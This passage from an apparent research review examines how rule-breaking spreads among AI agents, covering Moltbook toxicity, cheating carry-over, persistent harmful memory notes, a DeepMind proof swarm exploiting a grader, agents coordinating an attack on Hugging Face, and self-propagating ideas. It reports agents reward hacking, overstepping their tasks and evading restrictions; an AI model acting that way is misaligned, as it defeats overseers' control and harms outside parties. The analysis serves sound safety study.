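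Toxic accounts on Chirper.ai clustered together less than toxic accounts do in human networks. The researchers measured this with the assortativity coefficient, which is 0 if accounts form links regardless of toxicity and 1 if they link only to accounts of the same kind. It was 0.064 on Chirper.ai, compared with 0.125 and 0.150 in two human networks. When only accounts with at least four toxic posts counted as toxic, it rose to 0.100, compared with 0.200 and 0.228 in the human networks. Even this modest clustering on Chirper.ai is doubtful, because two other measures in the same study conflict with it. Under the stricter definition, links between toxic and non-toxic accounts were 1.66 times as common as expected, and links within each group were only 0.76 times as common as expected.

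Toxicity was not consistently rewarded with engagement either. Most accounts that had posted something toxic got slightly less engagement on those posts than on their others, but a fifth got far more. These accounts could expose many others to hostility. Accounts with at least one toxic post also had more engagement overall, but this may be because accounts that post more have more chances both to attract followers and to write something toxic.

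Some evidence suggests that accounts on Chirper.ai influenced one another. Over a year, the posts of connected accounts became much more alike, even when the accounts had started with no assigned personality. This finding is about what the accounts wrote about, not how hostile they were, and the same thing would happen if all accounts on the site were becoming more alike. The hostile hashtag #KillAllHumans reached only 91 accounts, while #AIRights reached 1,833. But #AIRights began with a much better-connected account, so we can't tell from this single comparison whether hostility limited the spread of #KillAllHumans. The researchers describe their study as descriptive, not causal.

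#### Conflict on Moltbook

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents during Moltbook's first month, from late January to the end of February 2026. They used a language model to identify conflict, which they defined as open antagonism toward another agent. Conflict appeared in 3.6% of comments on civil posts and 13.7% of comments on hostile ones. When the first comment was hostile, 25.9% of the comments that followed contained conflict, compared with 11.1% when it was not.

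The odds of conflict were therefore about 4.3 times as high after a hostile post, close to the 4.4 from CNN.com and much higher than the 1.7 in the human experiment. As on CNN.com, provocative subjects may account for much of the difference.

Feng and colleagues also found that most hostile comments received no reply and that the replies were mostly neutral, and they concluded that agents tend to disengage from conflict. But agents on Moltbook rarely replied to anything. Two thirds of posts received no comments, and only 0.5% of conversations went as far as a reply to a reply. To show that agents avoid conflict in particular, the researchers would have to compare hostile comments with civil ones that had an equal chance of attracting a reply. Still, if agents seldom answer one hostile comment with another, much of the conflict in hostile threads probably has a shared cause, such as the subject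 or the opening post.

People may also be responsible for some of this behaviour. Feng and colleagues cite work by Ning Li that separated human-influenced activity on Moltbook from autonomous activity and traced many of the platform's viral phenomena to humans.

#### Replies that enforce norms

Objections could slow the spread of hostility, but studies of Moltbook disagree about how common such objections are. *Form Without Function* found no evidence of enforcement, while Feng and colleagues found some when posts from mbc-20, a token-trading system, flooded the site. In communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, they found 886 posts discussing the flood, including 305 complaints. Some came from communities the flood had not reached.

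The two findings are compatible if complaining is different from enforcing. An agent that complains about spam to its own community does nothing to the spammer, and Feng and colleagues did not measure whether the complaints reduced the spam. The site also had nearly 600,000 token posts and only one complaint for about every 2,000 of them, although many of those posts appeared in communities that welcomed them.

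Warnings about dangerous advice are closer to enforcement. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) describes "selective social regulation" on the site. Feng and colleagues report that posts with instructions other agents could act on were significantly more likely to attract replies warning against unsafe behaviour.

Such warnings make engagement a less reliable sign of approval. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) found that over nine days on Moltbook, adversarial posts, such as attempts to manipulate other agents, received six times as much engagement as normal ones. Some of that engagement may have been criticism. The result doesn't contradict the weaker response to most toxic posts on Chirper.ai, because manipulation is not the same as rudeness.

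### Questionnaires before and after a game

Besides hostile language, a change in the attitudes an agent expresses could also show that other agents have influenced it. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, IBM researchers asked whether playing against a malicious agent causes such a change. Three agents played five rounds of a social dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying the others but all do better if everyone cooperates. In each round, they exchanged short messages, then chose whether to cooperate with each opponent.

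Before and after the game, the researchers asked agents yes/no questions about 12 traits, drawn from a set of 1,000 for each trait. An agent's score for a trait is the share of its answers that match the trait. In some games, all three players had the same default instructions, which described them only as competitive game players. In others, an agent with the default instructions played against one told to value the well-being of others and one told to win by any means, including lying.

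Scores could change simply because the agents had played a competitive game. The better measure of contagion is therefore how much more the default agent changed when one of its opponents was malicious:

| Model | Change in psychopathy score, default players only | Change with a malicious player | Difference | Average difference over four antisocial traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.17 | +0.35 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
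| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +0.09 | +0.16 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −0.01 | +0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +0.01 | +0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Contagion in this sense was substantial for Llama, moderate for DeepSeek and close to zero for Qwen and gpt-oss-120b. Qwen's scores on three of the four antisocial traits fell in both kinds of game, while gpt-oss-120b's scores barely changed. The paper's conclusion that language models tend to drift toward antisocial attitudes therefore fits only two of the four models tested.

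The evidence for the difference is also weaker than the total of more than 3,500 games suggests, because only 941 of them used these two conditions. The rest tested ways of preventing the change. The researchers tested whether scores changed after a game, but not whether they changed significantly more with a malicious player. The groups with a malicious player also included a benevolent one, which may have partly offset the malicious player's influence.

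#### What the answers mean

A higher psychopathy score doesn't show that an agent will treat anyone worse. The agent answers the questions with the game still in its context, so it may be answering as a competitive player who has just been betrayed. In games with a malicious player, repeating the default instructions throughout made psychopathy scores rise more, by 0.46 instead of 0.35 for Llama and by 0.30 instead of 0.16 for DeepSeek. This supports that reading, because the instructions contain nothing about lying or harming others but do remind the agent that it is a competitive player.

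Careless answers could also look like antisocial ones. An agent that answers yes/no questions at random will score about 0.5 on every trait. If it started near 0 on psychopathy and near 1 on agreeableness, random answers would raise the first score and lower the second by similar amounts. With a malicious player, Llama's psychopathy score rose by 0.35 and its agreeableness fell by 0.32, while DeepSeek's scores changed by 0.16 and 0.15. These similar changes don't prove that the answers were random, but the possibility is worth checking. The researchers could add questions that are unrelated to the game and have obvious answers. If agents also got more of these wrong after playing, the change in their trait scores would be partly noise.

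Counting betrayals in the game would measure conduct more directly, but an agent may betray a malicious opponent because cooperating with it earns a low score. An experimenter could rule out this explanation by scripting the other players to make the same moves in every game and varying only their messages. One group of agents would read friendly messages, and another would read boasts about cheating and contempt for anyone who cooperates. If the second group betrays more often, the messages must be responsible, because the opponents' moves and the payoffs are the same.

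## Checking what persists without mood or reputation

One objection to comparing agents with people is that models have no stable mood and no reputation to lose. In people, a bad mood raises trolling by itself, seems to outlast the thread and fades with time, while concern for reputation encourages restraint. The objection is largely right about mood. Exposure loses most of its effect once the text leaves the agent's context, which weakens drift. But notes that an agent saves can last far longer than a mood, which may strengthen drift. Nobody has properly tested whether a reputation would stop agents from copying a violation. The objection also overlooks that copies of one model have the same dispositions, while people's thresholds vary. This difference can strengthen or weaken drift.

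### Carry-over in the text

Vaid tested whether cheating carries over to a new problem in two experiments. In Experiment 7, gpt-5.6-luna agents worked on one problem while they could see either an accepted cheat or an empty record. They then received a second problem, with an empty record, in the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen the cheat, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of the others. In Experiment 11, a fresh agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's written notes, and the two rates were closer, at 39% and 32%.

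Experiment 7 had 84 conversations per condition, and Experiment 11 had 168 agents. If we treat the conversations and agents as independent, the gap in Experiment 7 is plausibly between 24 and 52 percentage points, and the gap in Experiment 11 between −3 and 17. The notes may therefore have carried over a modest part of the effect or none of it.

The gap within one conversation is far larger than the half-point rise in flag rates that exposure produced in people's next discussion on CNN.com, but it could arise without anything like a mood. When the agent got the second problem, the conversation still contained the teammate's cheat, the word "accepted" and, in most cases, probably the agent's own cheating code. The second problem also had the same kind of faulty test, so a trick that had worked once would work again. An experimenter could test which text matters by deleting either the teammate's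 submission or the agent's own code before the second problem. A second task with a different kind of rule, such as a ban on insults, would show whether the agent had become more willing to break rules in general or had only learned a trick.

Time alone doesn't calm an agent down, because if nobody adds anything to the conversation, the model receives the same text after a day as after a second. But earlier text can lose influence as more text follows it. In *Beyond Small Talk* (2026), simulated users disclosed something deeply personal and then returned to shallow disclosures. The deep disclosure's effect on the model's behaviour shrank over the next four turns. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) found a similar decline within a single reply. As two small models wrote their answers, the trace of the user's emotion in their activations faded, with anger and fear lasting longest.

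How quickly cheating would fade within a long conversation is unknown, because neither study measured rule-breaking and Vaid gave his agents only one further problem. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) offers a method that could be used to measure this. It compares how likely a behaviour is after a turn in which it occurred with how likely it is after a turn in which it did not. By this measure, the study found that behaviours such as hallucination carry over. In ordinary conversations, however, a difficult subject could cause two errors in a row without the first influencing the second. Vaid avoided this problem by controlling what agents saw during the first task.

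### States that resemble a mood

A model might still have something that works like a mood for the length of a conversation. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for one in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write stories about characters who felt it, then compared the model's activations across the stories to find a direction for each emotion.

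On seven programming tasks whose tests no legitimate code could pass, reward hacking rose from about 5% when the researchers steered the model most strongly away from the "desperate" direction to about 70% when they steered it most strongly toward it. Without steering, the model cheated 30% of the time on one of these tasks, so the 5% isn't its normal rate. Boosting the "calm" direction lowered cheating. In a separate test, boosting "angry", "desperate" or "afraid" made the model's replies harsher, so these states can affect hostile speech as well as cheating.

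But Sofroniew and colleagues found no emotional state that stayed active throughout a conversation. The directions mostly tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the words the model was reading or about to write. The researchers also trained a probe to detect a speaker's underlying emotion when the speaker was discussing something else. It did well on held-out dialogues of the same kind, but in ordinary documents, the passages it scored highest had little emotional content. They suggest that if a lasting state exists, the model may recover it from earlier text when it is relevant. For example, the model processed identical sentences about an anniversary party differently depending on whether the user had just said the marriage was going well or badly.

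#### What repeated failure does

Ordinary messages can't steer a model in this way, so a closer parallel to the hard quiz in Cheng and colleagues' trolling experiment is a model that keeps failing. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, either seven rejections of its answers or seven neutral replies. They then gave it a chance to misbehave, for example by opening a forbidden answer key or claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle. The model misbehaved 49% of the time after neutral replies and 65% of the time after rejections.

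That multiplies the odds by about 1.9, the same as the effect of the hard quiz on trolling. The similarity means little, because the behaviours are so different and almost all of the rise came from opening the answer key. Repeated rejection is also evidence that honest attempts are not working, which gives a model a reason to try another method whatever its mood.

The evidence that frustration caused the misbehaviour is mixed. Misbehaviour was more likely when a probe detected more frustration or desperation just before the opportunity to misbehave, even after Jhaveri and colleagues adjusted for the number of rejections. But steering the model toward desperation lowered misbehaviour slightly, by about as much as steering it in a random direction. The steering was weak, so this result doesn't rule out a causal role.

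The state also lacked some of the usual features of a mood. After one neutral turn, the frustration in Gemma's replies fell to nearly zero, although the model still reported negative feelings when asked. Earlier rejection also didn't make it worse at an unrelated task, correcting arithmetic errors. *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025) similarly found that traumatic stories raised the anxiety GPT-4 reported and that mindfulness exercises lowered it, though not to its starting level. A model's self-reports may therefore change more slowly than its conduct, or they may simply reflect the upsetting text still in its context.

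Gemma is also unusually prone to distress. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) repeatedly rejected answers from models in seven families. By the eighth turn, more than 70% of Gemma 3 27B's conversations showed strong distress, compared with less than 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average frustration score, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. Retraining on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated answers cut highly frustrated responses from 35% to 0.3%.

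Some models therefore have mood-like states within a conversation, which are produced by events in the text and may affect what the model does next. None of these studies tested whether reading another agent's insults or cheating produces such a state. An experimenter could repeat the trolling study's design by giving agents either rejections or neutral replies, then showing them a record with or without a teammate's violation. If the violation increased cheating much more after rejections than after neutral replies, that would mean frustration makes agents more susceptible to bad examples. The human experiment suggested this effect in people but did not establish it.

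### Saved notes can outlast a mood

Many agents keep a memory between sessions, so a violation can recur long after the conversation in which it began. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 20 scenarios. In the first session, an agent had a harmful or unwanted goal that it couldn't carry out, but it could write to its memory. In the second, an agent with ordinary instructions and an unrelated task read that memory and could have carried out the goal.

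In runs pooled across ten models, the second agent carried out the first agent's goal 58% of the time, with rates from 21% for Claude Opus 5 to 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It never did so when the first agent had ordinary instructions.

The researchers instructed the first agent to misbehave and searched automatically for the instructions that worked best, so these figures don't measure how often agents misbehave without being told to. When the instructions described only what the first agent cared about, without naming a goal or telling it to save anything, the rate fell to 18%. The first agent also didn't pick up its goal by watching another agent, so this is evidence about how long a violation can last, not about how exposure starts one.

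Time and unrelated work often made no difference. Das and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and scenario, inserting up to 100 other sessions between the one that saved a harmful note and the one that could act on it. Memory grew substantially in eight combinations, and in five of those the harmful action remained about as likely as at the start. In two of the remaining three, an agent in an intervening session flagged the note as suspicious. In the third, the action became less frequent as unrelated notes accumulated. Unlike a person's anger, which fades whether or not anyone deals with it, a saved instruction can keep its full effect until an agent rejects it or loses it among other text.

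Vaid's notes probably passed on so little cheating because his agents had no particular reason to recommend it to a successor, whereas the notes in the other study contained instructions for later sessions. The missing experiment would combine the two studies. An agent with ordinary instructions would see a teammate's accepted cheat, write its own notes, and hand them to a new agent. Researchers could then read the notes to check whether the successors that cheated were mainly those whose notes described the cheat as a useful method.

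### Reputation and punishment

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat in Vaid's experiments, even though it had no reputation to protect. It is more useful to ask whether a model that does cheat would cheat less if its reputation were at stake.

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, designed a direct measure of concern for reputation. Agents play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a social dilemma for two players. Some agents learn that future opponents will see their choice, and others that it will stay anonymous. The measure is

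effect of being observed = P(cooperation when public) − P(cooperation when anonymous)

The same comparison would work for cheating. An experimenter could tell half the agents in a team that future teammates will see their record of violations, then check whether the bad example has less effect on those agents.

Most experiments instead test whether reputation helps agents cooperate. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), self-interested agents wrote messages about one another's conduct. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), such gossip can sustain cooperation when agents read it before deciding how to act. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) also proposes reputation and gossip as a remedy, but *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* points out that the 2025 system relied on altruistic agents that the researchers had added.

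Reputation can also change the form of dishonesty. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated markets in which sellers knew better than buyers what the buyers needed. Among sellers instructed to care about efficiency, reputation reduced overcharging and the sale of inadequate services but increased the sale of unnecessary ones. Repeated dealings did little to restrain dishonest sellers, because the buyers did not enforce honesty.

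#### Punishment works differently on agents

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that being able to punish players who held back from a common fund raised people's final contributions by about twelve tokens, the game's currency, but lowered those of simulated agents by between 0.25 and 2.32. The agents also hardly retaliated, as receiving punishment in one round had almost no correlation with punishing others in the next (−0.13 to 0.12). If agents respond to insults in the same way, they lack one mechanism that can prolong human quarrels.

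Punishment affects different models differently, however. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) reviews an experiment in which Claude agents punished sparingly and scored somewhat higher, while Gemini agents punished too much and lost resources. The same paper notes that researchers often tell agents to maximise their score. An agent that behaves well in such a game may only be following that instruction, since a good reputation earns points. Agents in ordinary use are rarely scored on their standing with other agents, so the result may not carry over.

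Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, studied sanctions in a simulated town where agents could steal, punch one another and burn down buildings. In one of their studies, a punished agent typically committed its next crime within one hour of game time. But 54 of the 57 sanctions went to a single agent whose prompt had encouraged it to offend, so the result is better evidence about that agent than about whether punishment deters agents in general.

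The researchers also compared proving crimes from a tamper-proof record with relying on witnesses. The record raised the share of proven reports from 42% to 92%, and there were fewer crimes with it in four of five matched pairs of runs. If better proof had no effect on crime, at least four of the five pairs would still have fewer crimes with the record about 19% of the time. All the agents ran on Grok, and the researchers had helped to build the record system they were testing.

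A reputation system can also reduce violations in a group without improving any agent's conduct. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let agents report one another, with removal as the penalty. Badly behaved agents filed false reports to get competitors removed, so the researchers scored each agent's reliability from its record over time, which helped the system remove the right agents. A person with a bad reputation may reform to regain trust, but this system could succeed without any agent doing so.

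Reputation might even strengthen drift. If a team gives credit for accepted work, an agent that acts to improve its standing has another reason to copy a cheat that the team has accepted. Experiments on reputation should therefore vary both whether there is an audience and what it approves of.

### Copies of one model

Granovetter's riot spread through the whole crowd because each person had a slightly different threshold for joining in. Copies of one model lack that variety, so a team of them might all follow a rule or all break it at once. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson warns of such "sudden turns" and argues that when one copy starts to misbehave in a given context, others are likely to follow. He says the copies may influence one another, or something in their shared surroundings may cause them all to misbehave. Only the first is contagion, but either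 could make a whole population fail together.

Copies with identical dispositions can still act differently, because a model's output is partly random. Suppose every copy joins in with probability F(x) when a share x of the others are already cheating. On average, the share that cheats in the next round will be the same as in a crowd of people with fixed thresholds, where a share F(x) have thresholds of x or lower. Copies will therefore switch to cheating together only if their shared probability of cheating jumps from near 0 to near 1 as violations become visible.

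Models differ greatly in how readily they cheat after seeing another agent do it. In Vaid's Experiment 16, nearly every gpt-5.6-luna agent cheated after seeing one accepted cheat, but about a third of gpt-5.6-terra agents still did not cheat after seeing three. The terra result could mean that each agent had about a two-thirds chance of cheating on every problem, or that all the agents cheated on about two thirds of the problems and none cheated on the rest. Only the second explanation would fit the idea that copies of a model either all cheat or all refrain, and researchers would need the cheating rate for each problem to know which is right.

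Vaid's networks of 256 agents show how much the problem can matter. On one problem, cheating by gpt-5.6-luna reached 30% by the last round, while on the other no agent cheated at all. If p is the chance that an agent cheats on a particular problem, the variance in the share of n agents that cheat is

variance = average of p(1 − p) / n + variance of p between problems

The first part comes from chance differences between copies and shrinks as the group grows, while the second does not. For rates of 30% and 0% and 191 live agents in each network, the first part corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points and the second to 15. Copying within a network would increase the first part, and two problems are too few for a good estimate of the second. Still, these results support part of the argument from identical copies, that the same population can be safe on one task and vulnerable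 on another. Most agents followed the rule even on the vulnerable task.

Mixing models within a team would make extreme outcomes less likely but would not necessarily reduce average cheating. Suppose a team has equal numbers of gpt-5.6-luna, gpt-4.1, gpt-5.6-terra and Claude Opus 5.5 agents, and each agent sees one accepted cheat. At the rates Vaid measured (96%, 86%, 58% and 0%, respectively), 60% of the team would cheat. Four separate teams, each running one of these models, would have the same average, but nearly every agent in one team would cheat and none in another would. This assumes that an agent's response to a cheat does not depend on which model wrote it, which Vaid's experiments did not test.

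## Judging evidence from real incidents and open-ended runs

In most of the experiments above, researchers planted the first violation or decided which agents would see it. To find out whether violations also spread when nobody has arranged it, we have to look at real incidents and open-ended runs, in which agents pursue a goal and investigators read the logs afterwards. These cases can also show how fast a violation spread and what reasons the agents gave for joining in.

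Real incidents and open-ended runs can't show how much exposure increased rule-breaking, because they usually give only the rate of violations among agents that saw others break the rules. If 90% of those agents joined in, exposure may have raised the rate by 90 percentage points or by almost nothing, depending on how many would have broken the rules anyway.

An agent's stated reasons don't prove that its peers influenced it either. An agent that cites its peers may be justifying a choice it would have made anyway, as the Kimi K3 agents in the experiment by Ozer and colleagues may have been. Reported incidents are also a biased sample, because people rarely write about runs in which one agent cheated and no others followed.

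Detailed logs can help show whether one agent influenced another. In *The Troy Moment* (2026), teams of three agents share a message board on which every event has an identifier, so the researchers can tell whether an agent only saw a message, cited it, checked it or acted on it. Using a message's content is much better evidence of influence than merely having the message in view.

### A cheat in a library of proofs

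In September 2026, tbreak reported on *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, by Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind. The researchers gave 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, they set out to study collaboration, not to test whether agents would cheat.

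The agents could post on a bulletin board, message one another privately and read a library to which the system automatically added every accepted proof. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that the system would detect it. In the first hour, they properly solved 37 problems. One agent, prover-theta, then found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem to make the statement trivially true, and that the grader would accept the result. Other agents found these proofs in the library, worked out the trick and saved it in their own notes. Within 27 minutes, the grader had marked all 34 remaining problems as solved.

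Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports how the researchers classified the agents:

| Group | Share of agents | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the trick despite the rule |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused, and warned others, complained or boycotted |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on honest proofs |

Fourteen percent of all the agents cheated, but most never noticed the trick. Of the 38 that knew about it, 14 (37%) cheated and 24 objected. More might have cheated or objected if the problems had not run out so soon. The 34 false solutions are also weak evidence of how far the cheating spread, because a single agent could have produced them all by using the trick repeatedly.

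Since every agent ran on the same model, the split must have come from their assigned personas, what each had read, or chance. Some copies of a model can evidently cheat while others don't, even when all of them have the same information about a trick and the same incentive to use it.

#### Did the example cause the cheating?

A shared cause probably played some part. The agents had already solved the easier problems, so many of them were stuck at the same time, with the same flawed grader. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, so the first discovery was not a fluke, but this also makes it more plausible that several agents in one run found the trick separately. Still, some agents clearly learned it from the library, because they studied the false proofs to see how they worked.

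Agents had less opportunity to seek out others like themselves because they all had the same library. Those inclined to take shortcuts may still have studied the suspicious proofs more closely.

Learning a method could explain most of the exploiters' conduct, since they dismissed the rule outright and may have lacked only a working trick. The five converts are better evidence that other agents' conduct mattered, because these five held back before they cheated. One of them decided that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff" after its peers had cheated without consequences.

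But the converts also had a growing incentive to cheat. Each problem went permanently to the first agent to submit an accepted proof, so each problem won by cheating left fewer for honest agents. As the number of unclaimed problems fell, one agent wrote, "I need to accelerate my cheating speed now!"

The run is therefore good evidence that a working cheat can spread through a shared record without anyone encouraging it, but weak evidence about how much a bad example by itself makes agents more willing to cheat. To measure that effect, the researchers could repeat the run, keeping the false proofs out of the library and letting several agents earn credit for the same problem.

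#### Why the objectors could not stop it

The whistleblowers outnumbered the cheaters, but they had no control over the grader, the library or the allocation of credit, so they could only try to persuade others. One of them, prover-beta, told three peers that the false proofs had made no sense to them because "there is no math!" Others posted public warnings or demanded that the organisers strip the cheaters of credit and reopen the problems. Their formal complaints went to a feedback channel that nobody monitored during the run.

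Even a persuasive warning couldn't recover a problem that a cheater had already claimed, and agents had little time to spread one in 27 minutes. Agents that boycotted the task also left more problems to the cheaters. Some warnings may have helped the trick spread, since a public post by prover-rho named the general technique.

The objections are a reason for caution about the 24%. One agent, prover-phi, suspected that the researchers had planted the problems to test its alignment. If other whistleblowers suspected this too, agents in ordinary use might object less often.

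### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. It had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some found a way to exchange messages. A large group of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later let two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examine the agents' messages and reasoning.

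According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in, though some may have joined only briefly.

Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR describes one agent that refused to take part. METR also found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

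The remark about peers doesn't tell us how often agents followed others' example. METR had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

- 97 wanted access to the program that would score their work, or information about it.
- 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts.
- 25 had an assignment from another agent or were dividing up the work.
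- 21 wanted to help their peers or the group.

None of the categories covered joining because others had. An agent that accepts an assignment is following a request, not copying a violation it has seen. The investigators also had no time to check these classifications in detail.

Other episodes give stronger signs of influence. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing the test, after others urged them to do it for the group. A wish to pass can't easily explain that. But several of these agents believed they had little chance left, and one described its own stake as "maybe already near zero".

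Agents could also restrain one another. One asked the board for consent before emailing the owner of a private dataset. It dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). Signs of disapproval likewise reduced littering in the experiments by Cialdini and colleagues.

#### Agents that were already looking for a cheat

Anderson suggests instead that the board mostly brought together agents that were already misbehaving. They would have been unlikely to find it unless they were exploring ways to cheat, and it may then have helped them justify what they were doing. This could also explain why nobody reported the attack. Greenblatt (2026) similarly describes the attack as growing out of the agents' efforts to help one another cheat.

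Figures from OpenAI support this reading. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Each was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up as a task that some model had solved. Tasks that may have been impossible led agents both to look for cheats and to find the board, so these tasks are a shared cause of both behaviors as well as a source of self-selection. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to participate on the board.

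The models may have been unusually likely to join because OpenAI ran them with reduced safeguards to measure their full abilities and because, as Anderson notes, they also had "reduced cyber refusals". In later tests, OpenAI found that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The 90% participation rate is therefore a poor guide to how the company's public products would behave.

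The other feature is that OpenAI trains its models to work in teams. The company found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using improvised channels to collaborate. Anderson reports that it also thinks training agents to work under an orchestrator, a lead agent that hands out tasks, helped teach them to defer to other agents. If so, the agents were obeying requests more than following bad examples.

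Agents have improvised communication channels elsewhere too. Clark describes about 18,000 posts on a German wiki in which agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's asked for answers and shared ways around their restrictions. Anderson also cites a UK AI Security Institute report that agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across test runs through public code repositories. Shared training could partly explain why this happened more than once, but one company's training can't be the whole explanation.

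#### What the rival reading leaves unexplained

An agent that will cheat on its own test may still not attack an outside company. Participation in the attack among agents on the board rose from about 20% to more than 90% after one of them confirmed a breakthrough. The board clearly affected what these agents did, because most of them would have learned the news there. But the news also made the attack more promising, so they may have joined because they had learned that a method worked.

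Copying is hard to tell from independent invention, even when the agents' reasoning is available. METR traced the spread of a harmless custom, a personal mailbox where other agents could leave messages. One agent created a mailbox on 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent apparently came up with the same idea by itself. The first agent that the investigators found looking at another's mailbox and copying it did so later still. In a log showing only the mailboxes, all three would have looked like one idea spreading.

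The investigation also lacked an unexposed group, since nearly all the logs METR examined came from agents that had used the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but those that had not used the board mostly had easier tasks, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading. A better test would restart agents from the moment before they first read the board and show half of them a version without the cheating and the attack. The investigators could not run the main model, which made up about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had withdrawn it. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the incident, to analyse the logs, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

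OpenAI plausibly lists messages between agents among the causes of the misconduct. The incident is strong evidence that agents can pass on knowledge and recruit one another for prohibited work. It is weaker evidence than the DeepMind run that agents drift into rule-breaking through exposure to it, because the agents on the board were largely self-selected and many were answering requests.

### Ideas designed to spread

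A cheat spreads partly because it works. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that spread because they include an instruction to pass them on. The researchers had a language model write and repeatedly revise such ideas, keeping the versions that spread best. They then added one to a single agent's instructions and observed the effect on the others.

In one setting, six agents worked on a shared coding project, and the first agent could influence the others only through private messages. The ideas ranged from a love of whales to the belief that AI is superior to humans. An agent counted as infected if its final memory file clearly advocated the idea. The whale idea led one team to abandon its work and start a project on whale communication. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen model, but not among those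 running GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than benign ones.

Ideas also spread less when the first agent could reach only one other, which then had to pass the idea to the rest of the team. To test longer chains, Papadopoulos and colleagues had agents meet in pairs, then erased everything except their saved files before the next meeting. Some ideas survived ten handovers, but the researchers ran several meetings at every step and continued each chain only from agents that had caught the idea. If each meeting had a 20% chance of passing the idea on, a single chain of ten meetings would succeed about once in ten million attempts. The number of infected agents could still grow if each one met more than five others.

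The content often changed as it spread. A message about American dominance became one about the computer hardware and operating system the agents ran on, yet agents kept passing it on. Like the cheats in Hu and colleagues' coding chains, the ideas often shifted toward versions that later agents accepted more readily.

The coding team's sudden interest in whales must have come from the planted agent, because the other agents had ordinary instructions and the researchers arranged who could talk to whom. Shared causes and similar agents seeking each other out are therefore poor explanations. But the planted agent was recruiting, so the experiment is strong evidence that one agent's messages can redirect others, and only indirect evidence that agents drift into breaking rules after seeing another agent break one. Adopting an idea is also not always a violation, although abandoning the assigned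 work for it is.

Adding a brief warning about self-propagating ideas to an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune to them. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that giving an agent a simple prior belief could stop it from adopting a claim, but that removing a belief from a group was harder than preventing it. A warning may therefore be much less effective once most of a team has adopted the belief.

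Anderson suggests that self-propagating ideas may have been easy to stop partly because the kind that would arise and spread naturally is hard to simulate. The DeepMind run gives this some support. Its agents were warned against cheating from the start, but they could see accepted cheats in the library, and at least one agent that switched to cheating concluded that nobody was enforcing the rule. Nothing comparable contradicted the warning about self-propagating ideas.

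## Limiting the spread

An operator can act before anyone sees a violation, while it is visible, or after others have read or copied it. Removing a violation lowers n in the slope n[f(1) − f(0)], where n is the number of agents that see it. A warning lowers f(1), the chance that an agent breaks the rule after seeing the violation. The evidence on people supports setting clear rules and quietly removing hostile comments. For agents, researchers have mostly tested warnings and code review.

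### Before anyone sees a violation

#### Stating the rules

Matias (2019), in *Preventing Online Harassment and Increasing Group Participation*, tested a very low-effort measure on r/science, a Reddit community with 13 million subscribers. He randomly chose which discussions would have a notice of the rules at the top. Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups* quotes the notice, which listed what moderators would remove, including abusive and off-topic comments, and gave the number of moderators as 1,200.

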